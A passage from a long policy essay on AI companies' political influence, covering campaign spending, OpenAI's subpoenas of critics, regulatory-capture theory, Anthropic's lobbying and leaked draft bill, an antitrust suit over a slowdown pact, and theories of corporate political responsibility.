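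Those statistics matter because lawmakers' fear of a political group depends on its reputation. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, Fairshake took credit, and legislators concluded that opposing cryptocurrency was politically risky. Brown returned to the Senate in 2026 despite $64 million in spending by the industry, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future poses even less of a threat, because its best-known defeated opponent lost to another supporter of the same law.

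### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also put pressure on critics through the courts. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from nonprofit control. In 2025 OpenAI used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, by NBC News's count. A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

Calvin was among the recipients. In October 2025 he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the demand to his home at dinner time in August. Encode, which had three staff, was then campaigning for California's SB 53 and had earlier filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He refused to hand them over and accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters while legislators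 were still debating it.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a record of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. Johnston later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in court, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they were working with Musk. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin and Johnston both said that Musk did not fund their organisations.

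Kwon's explanation justifies some of the demands, since a company being sued by a competitor may reasonably ask whether that competitor is paying the groups that support the lawsuit. But it is hard to see why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with its corporate structure, or a list of the journalists a critic had spoken to. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

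SB 53 became law a month after Calvin received the subpoena, and there is no sign that the subpoena changed the bill. An outcome test would therefore find no capture, but OpenAI does worse on a process test because its demands made it harder for critics to answer the company. OpenAI can easily afford to send a broad subpoena, while a group with three employees may lose weeks of work responding to it. Former employees may also stop talking to critics if they think OpenAI could read the messages.

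### Does it matter what the money is for?

Supporters of Public First would say its aim makes its spending different. An AI developer's products may injure people who never agreed to the risk, so supporters would consider paying to elect legislators who would limit that risk better than paying to defeat them, particularly when the limits would also bind the donor.

They can add that the other side started the campaign spending. Larsen said his decision to help Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". If nobody had answered those threats, legislators would have learned that sponsoring a safety bill brings an $8 million attack and no help. Kovacevich thinks the conflict started earlier, and that Leading the Future would not exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted state AI laws. But supporting a bill in public is much milder than raising $100 million to defeat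 the people who write such bills.

Campaign Legal Center rejects the distinction and counts Anthropic's money together with everyone else's. It objects that a few very rich donors drown out ordinary voters, and this objection applies equally whether or not the donors want audits. Leading the Future's donors can also describe their aim as a public good, because they argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow American developers and help China.

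A donor's aim matters, because knowingly paying for a dangerous exemption is worse than paying to prevent one. But a good aim gives the donor no extra right to choose a district's representative. Outside spending in one Manhattan primary exceeded $40 million, and much of it came from people who lived elsewhere and cared about a single issue. Public First's share was about twice Leading the Future's.

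The methods also deserve separate judgment. Helping a legislator who is under attack protects their freedom to propose a law, while making an example of a legislator is meant to discourage others from proposing one. When people who are angry about an AI bill pay for an advertisement about immigration, they also keep voters from judging the dispute over the bill. Public First would deserve the same criticism if it used either tactic, even in support of good rules.

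## When a company asks for stricter rules

Companies usually lobby for lighter rules, so a request for stricter ones can look like a sign of good faith. Anthropic says it asks for stricter rules because AI is dangerous. Its critics say the rules would hurt its competitors more than they would hurt Anthropic. Both could be true. By the early 1980s, economists had explained how a company can benefit from a rule that burdens it, if the rule burdens its competitors more.

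### How a costly rule can pay for itself

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a large company can weaken its competitors. It can sell below cost until they give up, but because it sells more than they do, it loses money faster and can only hope to earn it back later. It can also raise its competitors' costs. They then produce less, and the large company can raise its price or sell more immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market. A mandatory product standard, for example, can shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company that wanted it.

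If the rule also costs the large company something, it still gains as long as the market price rises by more than the rule adds to its own average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price rise equals the increase in competitors' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) divided by

1 + e / ((1 − s) × f)

where s is the large company's market share, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and f is the percentage by which competitors expand output when it does. With s = 0.6, e = 0.5 and f = 2, the divisor is 1.625. A rule that adds $1 to competitors' marginal cost then raises the price by about 62 cents, and the large company gains if its own average cost goes up by less than that. If customers could easily do without the product, e would be high and the price would hardly move.

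Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety law is fixed, because a set of dangerous-capability tests costs about the same however many customers a developer has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that early theory about raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it helps a large company mainly by driving out small competitors or deterring new ones.

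Suppose a law costs each developer it covers $20 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first if the law covers every developer and then if it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Law covers everyone | Law exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |

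Few companies could lose 20% of their revenue and survive. If the smallest company closed and the largest gained $40 million of its sales, half of it profit, that $20 million would offset what the law cost the largest company.

The exemption removes that advantage and leaves the largest company slightly worse off than it would be with no law. But it creates a new problem for mid-sized companies. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million earns $20 million more and must spend all of it on compliance. Several tiers with gradually heavier duties, as in the FRONTIER Act, make these jumps in cost smaller.

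What the threshold measures also matters. A new developer with rich investors and almost no customers would escape a threshold based on revenue, but not one based on computing power.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already understood it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains their fear using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the bars' customers buy from them instead. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also makes the bootleggers richer.

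Yandle later called his bootleggers and Baptists theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains why some rules find support, but the merits of a Sunday closing law don't depend on whether Baptists or bootleggers want it. The theory also treats the two as separate groups, but one AI company can easily be both. Its researchers may sincerely fear what they are building, while its finance staff notice that the proposed rules would benefit the company.

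Companies can also have a selfish reason to want rules that hurt nobody. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, well-placed safety standards that bind both companies can leave them both better off than no regulation would, because each can count on the other to do its part.

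### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then still at the White House, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's customers. The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are mostly not its competitors.

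In June 2026, Amodei proposed much stronger federal rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would have to check every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

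The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares AI companies that ask for stricter rules to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass. Its main concern is open models, which anyone can download and run. Commenters quoted in 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) likewise suspect that Anthropic wants to suppress open models because they threaten its business.

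Someone at Anthropic answered the broader charge in a post on X, archived by The Code. The post says the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers, itself included, and give smaller competitors an advantage. It cites the exemptions in SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, and says Anthropic objected that SB 1047's cut-off was too low. It also says the company has asked for more rigorous federal testing of frontier models than of weaker ones.

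The post overstates SB 53's exemption for small developers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish some basic information and report serious incidents. But the exemption covers the most expensive duties, which is enough to refute the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic's richest competitors, Google and Meta, could also bear a fixed cost more easily than Anthropic.

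The charge about open models is harder to dismiss. A closed model may pass a safety test because of safeguards that its developer controls, while users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A strict testing law might therefore block an open model but allow an equally capable closed one. This would help Anthropic, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk. In Yandle's terms, the bootlegger and the Baptist want the same clause here, and it has to be judged on whether open models above the threshold are dangerous enough to justify it.

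### The opposite charge

Other critics think companies talk about safety to avoid binding law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways to reduce a law's burden. A company can arrange its conduct so that the law no longer applies, or it can get the law changed. Yew and Judge argue that safety research can help companies change the law. In their account, companies publish tests, along with voluntary frameworks that commit them to certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Officials then come to see these as the natural way to govern AI, and binding rules as premature or unnecessary.

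Two of their examples concern how young the science of testing is. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should concentrate on maturing "nascent" methods for evaluating risks and capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic said of SB 1047 that the field's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar pattern, in which the US government largely adopted the industry's approach to safety and much of the industry then fought SB 1047, a narrow bill that would have made a few basic duties compulsory.

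Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety methods fail or that the companies are insincere. This makes their argument fairer but harder to test, since a company that truly believed the science was immature would have said the same thing. A company's later statements are better evidence of what it believed. Two years after calling prescriptive laws premature, Anthropic asked for compulsory testing, as one would expect if it had meant the objection.

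An accusation of capture can also serve a company that wants no law at all. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in a widely read essay that cast chief executives who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen, later a major donor to Leading the Future, had invested heavily in AI companies that would benefit from light rules. He may still have been right about some of the executives.

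### What the companies asked for

Specific requests give better evidence than either charge does.

| Request | Who would be covered | Who would be spared | The company's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021: keep open-source software out of the EU's AI Act | Developers of closed systems | Anyone releasing open-source software, including Google | Lower |
| OpenAI, 2022: don't treat GPT-3 as high-risk in itself | Businesses that put the model to high-risk uses | OpenAI, as the model's developer | Lower |
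| Anthropic, 2025: pass SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the main duties falling on large ones | Small developers, from most duties | About the same |
| Anthropic, June 2026: compulsory testing and a power to block models | Developers above a computing threshold | Everyone below it | Higher, and very high if the government blocked a model |

Google and OpenAI asked for exemptions that would have saved them money, which fits Yew and Judge's accusation. The EU largely granted Google's request, though open-source systems still fall under the Act if their use is high-risk. OpenAI's request would also have left the duties with the businesses that adapt its models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* finds that weak rules placed only on such businesses can make AI less safe.

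SB 53 is close to the nearly costless standard that Salop and Scheffman describe, because Anthropic already did most of what the law required. But because of the exemption, the law burdens few of the companies that a predatory firm would target. The June proposal is the hardest to explain by self-interest, since a single blocked model could cost Anthropic far more than it would gain from one competitor's compliance costs.

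### Public calls and private texts

A company may also ask for strict rules in public and argue for weaker ones in private. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licences. The year before, OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk category.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other. A licence for the most powerful models would have applied mainly to future systems, while the EU's duties threatened products that OpenAI was already selling. But a senator who heard only the testimony would have overestimated OpenAI's support for binding rules. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that compulsory government approval before release would be "disastrous". Because he said so in public, anyone could criticise him for changing his mind.

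The best-documented recent case involves Anthropic. On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act and finds it much weaker:

- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
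- To stop a dangerous model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

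Hashim also says the draft handles company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic had reason to fear arbitrary decisions by officials after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Amodei's June essay had already asked for safeguards against political favouritism. A court hearing is one such safeguard, but the draft included very little that would help the government win one.

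Anthropic's two positions differ most on preemption. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, responded that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the response at length and objects that the draft contained no such standard. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino promised to revise the preemption language.

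In a fuller explanation on 7 December, Amodei said some congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's framework as legal text and the staff who wrote it had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He said he would have read every word of a serious bill twice and probably published the text, 凤凰网 reports.

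In the same post, Amodei describes what he considers serious work. For SB 1047, he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter to the legislature and telephoned the governor. Since SB 53 passed, Anthropic has pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he believes it played a key part in Illinois. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, is more critical, and says that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed a far weaker law. Anthropic did oppose the original version of SB 1047. After the bill was amended, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it did not endorse the bill.

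Amodei's explanation makes carelessness more likely than deceit. But the offices that received the draft had good reason to think it described what Anthropic wanted, and they could have copied its weakest clauses into a bill without learning that the chief executive hadn't read them. Outsiders could compare the draft with Anthropic's public position only because someone leaked it.

### Asking for permission to coordinate

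Anthropic has also asked the government to let competitors work together. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development. He also wrote that some safety conversations between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed, the day the essay was published, to match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators.

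Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if the companies had agreed to raise prices. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) concluded that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

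On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and uses no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It asks for triple damages. The subscribers' lawyers argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that their decision to go ahead without one proves intent.

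The subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. A sincere motive may therefore do little to protect the AI companies. If courts also treat a public request for permission as evidence of guilt, other companies will have a good reason not to make one.

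Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls it a bid to form a cartel. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Mills (2026) describes a narrower option in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

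The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the developers had already shown that their incentives were wrong and wanted the government to regulate them directly. The Chamber chose the panel and quotes its members anonymously, so their answers are informed opinions and not a survey of the profession.

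An agreement among companies to slow down deserves more suspicion than a request for a strict law. A law usually burdens the companies it covers, but an agreement to slow down could save them billions in computing costs without any of them falling behind the others. The companies would also choose what to slow and when to stop. Anthropic's preferred version would let developers who are catching up continue, according to the post archived by The Code, so the leaders would at least give up some of their lead. If slowing down is necessary, a government limit could achieve it without requiring customers to trust an agreement among sellers. The best argument for letting the companies agree among themselves is that Congress may take too long to act.

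### When motives matter to a lawmaker

The best evidence of a company's motives is how it responds to an amendment that keeps the protection but removes the company's advantage. If the law exempts competitors too small to build dangerous models, a developer that wants safety loses little, but one that wants fewer competitors will fight the exemption. Anthropic does well on this test, since it endorsed SB 53, which included an exemption, and says it wanted a more generous one in SB 1047.

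Private drafts are better evidence than essays, because a company writes them for people who could turn them into law. Anthropic does much worse on this evidence. Its willingness to accept burdens counts in its favour, but a company risks little by proposing a law that is unlikely to pass, so Anthropic's support for laws that legislators are about to vote on should count for more.

Legislators can make many decisions without knowing why a company wants stricter rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, a view that doesn't depend on whether either company is sincere. If independent experts can show that a testing requirement would prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost, a company's selfish reasons for supporting it don't make it a worse law.

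A company's motives matter much more when legislators have to take its word for something, such as the results of a test that nobody else can run. In the cheap-talk model, a developer's call for strict rules was informative because the developer always wanted lenient ones. That no longer holds if the developer might profit from the costs that strict rules impose on its competitors. It could then exaggerate a danger as well as hide one, and legislators who don't know which it would prefer can learn less from either message.

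## What theories of corporate political responsibility demand

Legislators can often ignore a company's motives, but a company that wants to behave well has to decide what it owes them. Philosophers and management scholars disagreed about this long before AI companies existed. Their positions range from allowing a company to lobby for whatever is profitable to saying it should stay out of policymaking altogether.

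### Profit within the rules of the game

The best-known answer comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine* that a company's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules of the game. He took those rules to mean "open and free competition without deception or fraud". Rauterberg (2016) contrasts this shareholder theory with the leading view in business ethics, that managers should balance the interests of everyone the company affects.

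Friedman's best argument is as much about democracy as economics. Executives who spend shareholders' money on a social cause are in effect collecting a tax and deciding how to spend it, although nobody elected them to do either. If a developer's chief executive thinks society needs slower AI, Friedman would advise them to persuade other voters as a private citizen and leave the decision to the government. Some of Friedman's political opponents agree with his argument about democracy. According to Kampourakis (2020), in *CSR and the Public/Private Divide*, the scholar Ellen Hertz starts from the same split between business and government. Hertz concludes that corporate social responsibility (CSR), the idea that companies owe society more than obedience to the law, cannot replace democratic decisions about the public interest.

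The argument works only if someone other than the company writes the rules. Suppose a developer could save $20 million a year by spending $2 million on lobbyists to remove an audit requirement. If the lobbying is legal, Friedman's principle seems to imply that the managers should do it. The law is then no longer an independent limit on the pursuit of profit, because the company has helped shape it to increase its profits.

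Friedman saw part of this problem, and often complained about businesspeople who praised free enterprise while asking the government to protect them from it. One could read "open and free competition" as ruling out lobbying for tariffs or barriers against newcomers, but not lobbying against a safety rule, since competition can be open and free without one. A defender could reply that lobbying is competitive too, because other interests push back. That reply is less convincing in AI, where industry has most of the lobbyists and much of the information.

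### When companies take on public tasks

Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, two management scholars, set out the main alternative in papers published in 2007 and 2011. Their theory, political CSR, treats companies as political actors with a duty to justify their influence in public. It starts from the claim that the law no longer reliably limits what large companies do. Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016), in *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, give three reasons:

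- no binding international law covers companies that operate across borders;
- a multinational can choose where to work, and so can play governments off against one another;
- many multinationals operate in war zones or under weak or repressive governments.

From the late 1980s, campaigners attacked companies that had profited from these gaps, for example by using suppliers that employed children. Some companies responded by doing work that people usually expect of governments. They wrote codes of conduct, inspected factories and paid for health care.

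Scherer and Palazzo argue that a company doing such work has political power and should have to justify how it uses that power. They borrow their standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and rational discussion. In *Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Scherer (2011) writes that companies share political responsibility in three areas: regulating themselves, taking part openly in political decisions, and investing in the common good.

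Scherer's favourite example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Campaign groups and companies founded it in 1993, a year after governments at a UN conference failed to agree on standards for protecting forests. It divides its members into three voting chambers (environmental, social and economic) to balance the companies' votes against everyone else's.

The strongest argument for political CSR is that companies hold political power whether or not anyone approves. A frontier developer decides which capabilities are too dangerous to release, often before any law governs the decision. If it counted as an ordinary private seller, it would owe nobody an explanation for those decisions.

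Scherer and colleagues define political CSR as covering cases where public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to act. The theory fits AI only in part. A developer's model may reach dozens of countries that have no AI law and no way to test the model, but Congress and the European Union can legislate and mainly lack knowledge and time. The word "unwilling" also creates a loophole. A company could lobby against a law, watch it fail, and then offer its own voluntary scheme on the ground that the government was unwilling to act.

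Scherer and colleagues conceded in 2016 that the debate might have been too sceptical about government regulation, noting that states had begun to reassert control over multinationals, for example by punishing bribery abroad. The theory also has little to offer on ordinary lobbying. According to the research review *Lobbying and the responsible firm* (2018), this literature left lobbying out, and Palazzo and Scherer once dismissed it as "mere lobbyism".

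### The democratic objection

Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, accept the ideal that citizens should govern themselves by reasoning together, and argue that political CSR violates it. They distinguish "supervising authorities", who hold others to account, from "functionaries", who must answer for what they do. In their view, a company should be a functionary, but political CSR includes it among those who decide what companies must do, so the company helps to supervise itself. The theory was meant to remedy a deficit of democratic control over companies, but on this argument the deficit remains.

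Individuals have a claim to take part in making rules because rules can make their lives better or worse. A company has no life of its own, so it has no such claim to a seat on its own behalf. The "interests of OpenAI" can only be shorthand for the interests of its staff, investors and customers. Those who are citizens already have a say, and a seat for OpenAI would give them a second one.

Or the company might claim to represent other people. In a set of slides, Hussain and Moriarty list features that would qualify an organisation to do so, including having members, requiring them to accept a political view when they join, having members with similar views, and responding to those members. People join Amnesty International because they agree with it, so it does well on these tests. People mostly take a job at a company for the pay and buy its shares for the return. Hussain and Moriarty compare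 a company to a basketball team, whose players join and leave for reasons to do with basketball. They would therefore limit policymaking under political CSR to campaign groups and other organisations that pass the tests, though companies could still contribute as expert consultants.

The objection applies even to a company that means well. A lobbyist who asks for a tax break openly presents one interest among many, and officials can weigh it as such. A company that presents itself as a guardian of public safety asks officials to trust its judgment of the public interest. If they do, it gains political authority without being accountable to voters. Dario Amodei may be right about the dangers of AI, but Americans who disagree with him have no vote on whether he leads Anthropic.

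Willke and Willke (2008), in *Corporate Moral Legitimacy and the Legitimacy of Morals*, likewise reject the "politicized corporation", because they think modern societies work better when business and politics keep to their own spheres. Bauer's *Responsible Lobbying* (2015) quotes their view that "the only legitimate guardians of the public interests are governments".

Anthropic is a harder case than a basketball team. Many of its staff joined partly out of concern about AI, which gives it a somewhat better claim to speak for people who share that concern. But most of its investors and customers did not agree to a political view. Its claim would be no better than that of a small safety nonprofit, which has no huge business to protect.

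In defense of political CSR, Scherer and colleagues reply that they never claimed private rules were better than laws. They wanted to explain how such rules could be legitimate where governments are absent, corrupt or repressive, and where private rules may be the only ones available. This is a good answer for a clothing company whose suppliers work in a country without factory inspectors, but it gives an AI developer no special standing in Washington.

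Barlow (2021), in *Deliberation Without Democracy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, grants that schemes run partly by companies are undemocratic but denies that this matters much. Laws need democratic approval because the state can force people to obey them, whereas the Forest Stewardship Council can only offer companies a better reputation. If it took away the companies' votes, they could join or set up a weaker scheme. More than 50 rival forestry certificates appeared within a decade of its founding, even though companies had a vote.

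Barlow's argument would defend the White House accord, which companies can leave without breaking any law, but not a company's role in writing a statute. Even in voluntary schemes, the discussion is often less open than the theory requires. In a database of international schemes that Barlow cites, only 14% let representatives of affected communities take part in decisions as of 2016.

Another reply is to make companies themselves more democratic. Kroll and Edinger-Schons (2023) call for research into this possibility in *Corporate power and democracy*. Giving employees votes would help a developer represent them, but an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would mostly hurt people who are neither its employees nor its customers.

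Companies also have no vote in Congress, so a lobbyist's formal role there is already close to the consultant's role that Hussain and Moriarty recommend. Their objection applies more directly where a company helps make the decision, as its engineers do on a technical standards committee, or as Boeing's employees did when they certified aircraft for the government. It is a good argument against giving developers that kind of authority, but a much weaker one against letting them testify. Still, an adviser who alone knows the facts can steer a decision without a vote.

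### Lobbying as public argument

Lock and Seele (2016), in *Deliberative Lobbying*, try to bring lobbying within political CSR. They noticed that companies were claiming to help solve public problems while their lobbyists worked against the solutions. Their proposed minimum standard for avoiding this contradiction is lobbying based on discourse, transparency and accountability. For a developer, discourse would mean giving reasons and responding to people who disagree. Transparency would mean letting the public see what the developer asked for, and accountability would mean answering for the request later, including when the advice turned out to be wrong.

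The standards demand more of a company if they cover its aims as well as its methods. In *Why Should We Care about Marriage Equality?*, Wettstein and Baur (2015) distinguish "ethical lobbying", which lets a company pursue its own interest by honest means, from "lobbying for good", which also requires an aim beyond the company's finances. They draw on the political scientist David Vogel, who gives two reasons why a company might want a stricter law. It may hope to profit from being ahead of its competitors, or it may want to keep behaving well without being undercut by less careful ones. Wettstein and Baur count only the second as lobbying for good. Either motive could explain Anthropic's support for SB 53.

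Like a process test for capture, standards for methods are easier to apply than standards for aims, and they let the company keep sharing what it knows. But companies can easily overrate their own compliance. In 2013 Bauer surveyed 142 people who lobbied the EU, half of them employed by companies and half by consultancies. Asked whether their company or client achieved a high degree of responsible lobbying, 128 agreed and nobody disagreed. Campaigners in Brussels would have answered differently, and Bauer accepts that the respondents may have flattered themselves. Companies can also overrate their compliance with published lobbying codes where nobody outside the profession enforces them. Nor can they count on being rewarded for lobbying responsibly, since the survey found only a weak link between responsible lobbying and success.

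Habermas's ideal of discourse, in which the better argument wins, requires each side to be able to test the other's claims and to be willing to change its mind. A safety group cannot test a claim about a model it has never seen, and a lobbyist cannot concede a point in a hearing if the company's position is already fixed. Dawkins argues in *Varieties of Deliberation* that political CSR defines deliberation too narrowly and should value useful speech over reciprocity and charity. By that standard, a developer could argue hard for its own position as long as the committee learned something from the argument. This standard is more realistic, but it makes disclosure more important, because the committee can no longer assume that the developer is trying to be fair.

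### Heath's limits on profit-seeking

The philosopher Joseph Heath agrees with Friedman that companies may compete for profit, but thinks Friedman forgot why society allows it. Heath's market failures approach, set out in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), starts from Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Competition tends towards this state only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are getting and companies bearing the costs they cause. When a condition fails, which economists call a market failure, a company can profit without benefiting anyone else.

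Suppose a developer can earn $100 million by releasing a model early, but the early release creates a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage to people who are not its customers. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the profit. If the developer won't have to pay for the damage, the release is profitable for the company and bad for society. Heath would call it wrong to profit this way, because such profits undermine the social benefits that justify seeking profit.

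Several of Heath's rules apply directly to lobbying. A company should not oppose regulation that aims to correct a market failure, seek tariffs or similar protection, or put up barriers to new competitors. Heath compares these rules to sportsmanship. A team may try as hard as it likes to win, but it shouldn't cheat or exploit loopholes. *Markets, Games, and Lobbying* applies Heath's model to lobbying and treats the market as a staged competition, justified because it tends to produce efficient results.

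This approach gives Friedman's followers a reason to limit lobbying without giving up their belief in markets. It also covers both main kinds of regulatory capture, since a developer may not weaken a rule that protects outsiders or support a rule to shut out a start-up.

*Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that a company which obtains a harmful privilege from officials has exploited a government failure, and that Heath is wrong to list this among market failures. The distinction matters because people usually answer a market failure with more regulation, but if officials are handing out favours, it may be better to limit what they can hand out.

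Endörfer and Larue object in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach permits significant harms even in a perfect market, and that it requires either too much or too little in real markets. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if one condition for efficiency fails, meeting more of the others may make things worse, which helps explain why real markets are difficult for Heath's approach. For example, breaking up a polluting monopoly can lower prices, raise sales and increase pollution. Similarly, more competitors in AI could mean a faster race and less time for safety work. Heath's rule against blocking newcomers would then conflict with the rule against harming outsiders.

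Applying Heath's rule also requires deciding which regulations correct a market failure. Lobbyists almost always argue that a bill addresses a real problem badly, rather than attacking safety itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic did this when he criticised New York's RAISE Act, and sometimes such critics are right. If the rule covered every bill with a good aim, companies could never object to a badly designed one, but if it covered only well-designed bills, any company could exempt itself by finding a flaw. A workable reading would let a developer propose a cheaper way to get the same protection, but not lobby for less protection.

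### Keeping companies out

Some public health experts think that certain companies should not take part in policymaking at all. Their model is the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which has more than 180 parties, though the United States has never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests."

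That sentence doesn't ban contact, but guidelines the parties adopted in 2008 come close. They describe the conflict between the industry and public health as "fundamental and irreconcilable". Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulating them, and in public where possible. Governments should reject laws drafted by the industry and voluntary agreements it offers in place of laws, and should keep industry employees off the committees that set tobacco policy. They should still require the companies to disclose information about their products, sales and lobbying.

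The case for excluding tobacco companies rests partly on their record. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major American tobacco companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades. The case also rests on a conflict of incentives, because a health ministry wants people to stop smoking and a cigarette company cannot survive if they do. Better conduct in meetings would not remove that conflict. The cheap-talk model supports exclusion because a regulator learns nothing from an adviser whose aims are too far from its own, and so loses no information by not consulting it.

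Researchers have proposed similar treatment for food and drink companies. Lock and Seele wrote partly to oppose this, and they present deliberative lobbying as an argument for keeping self-regulation and letting companies stay in the political process.

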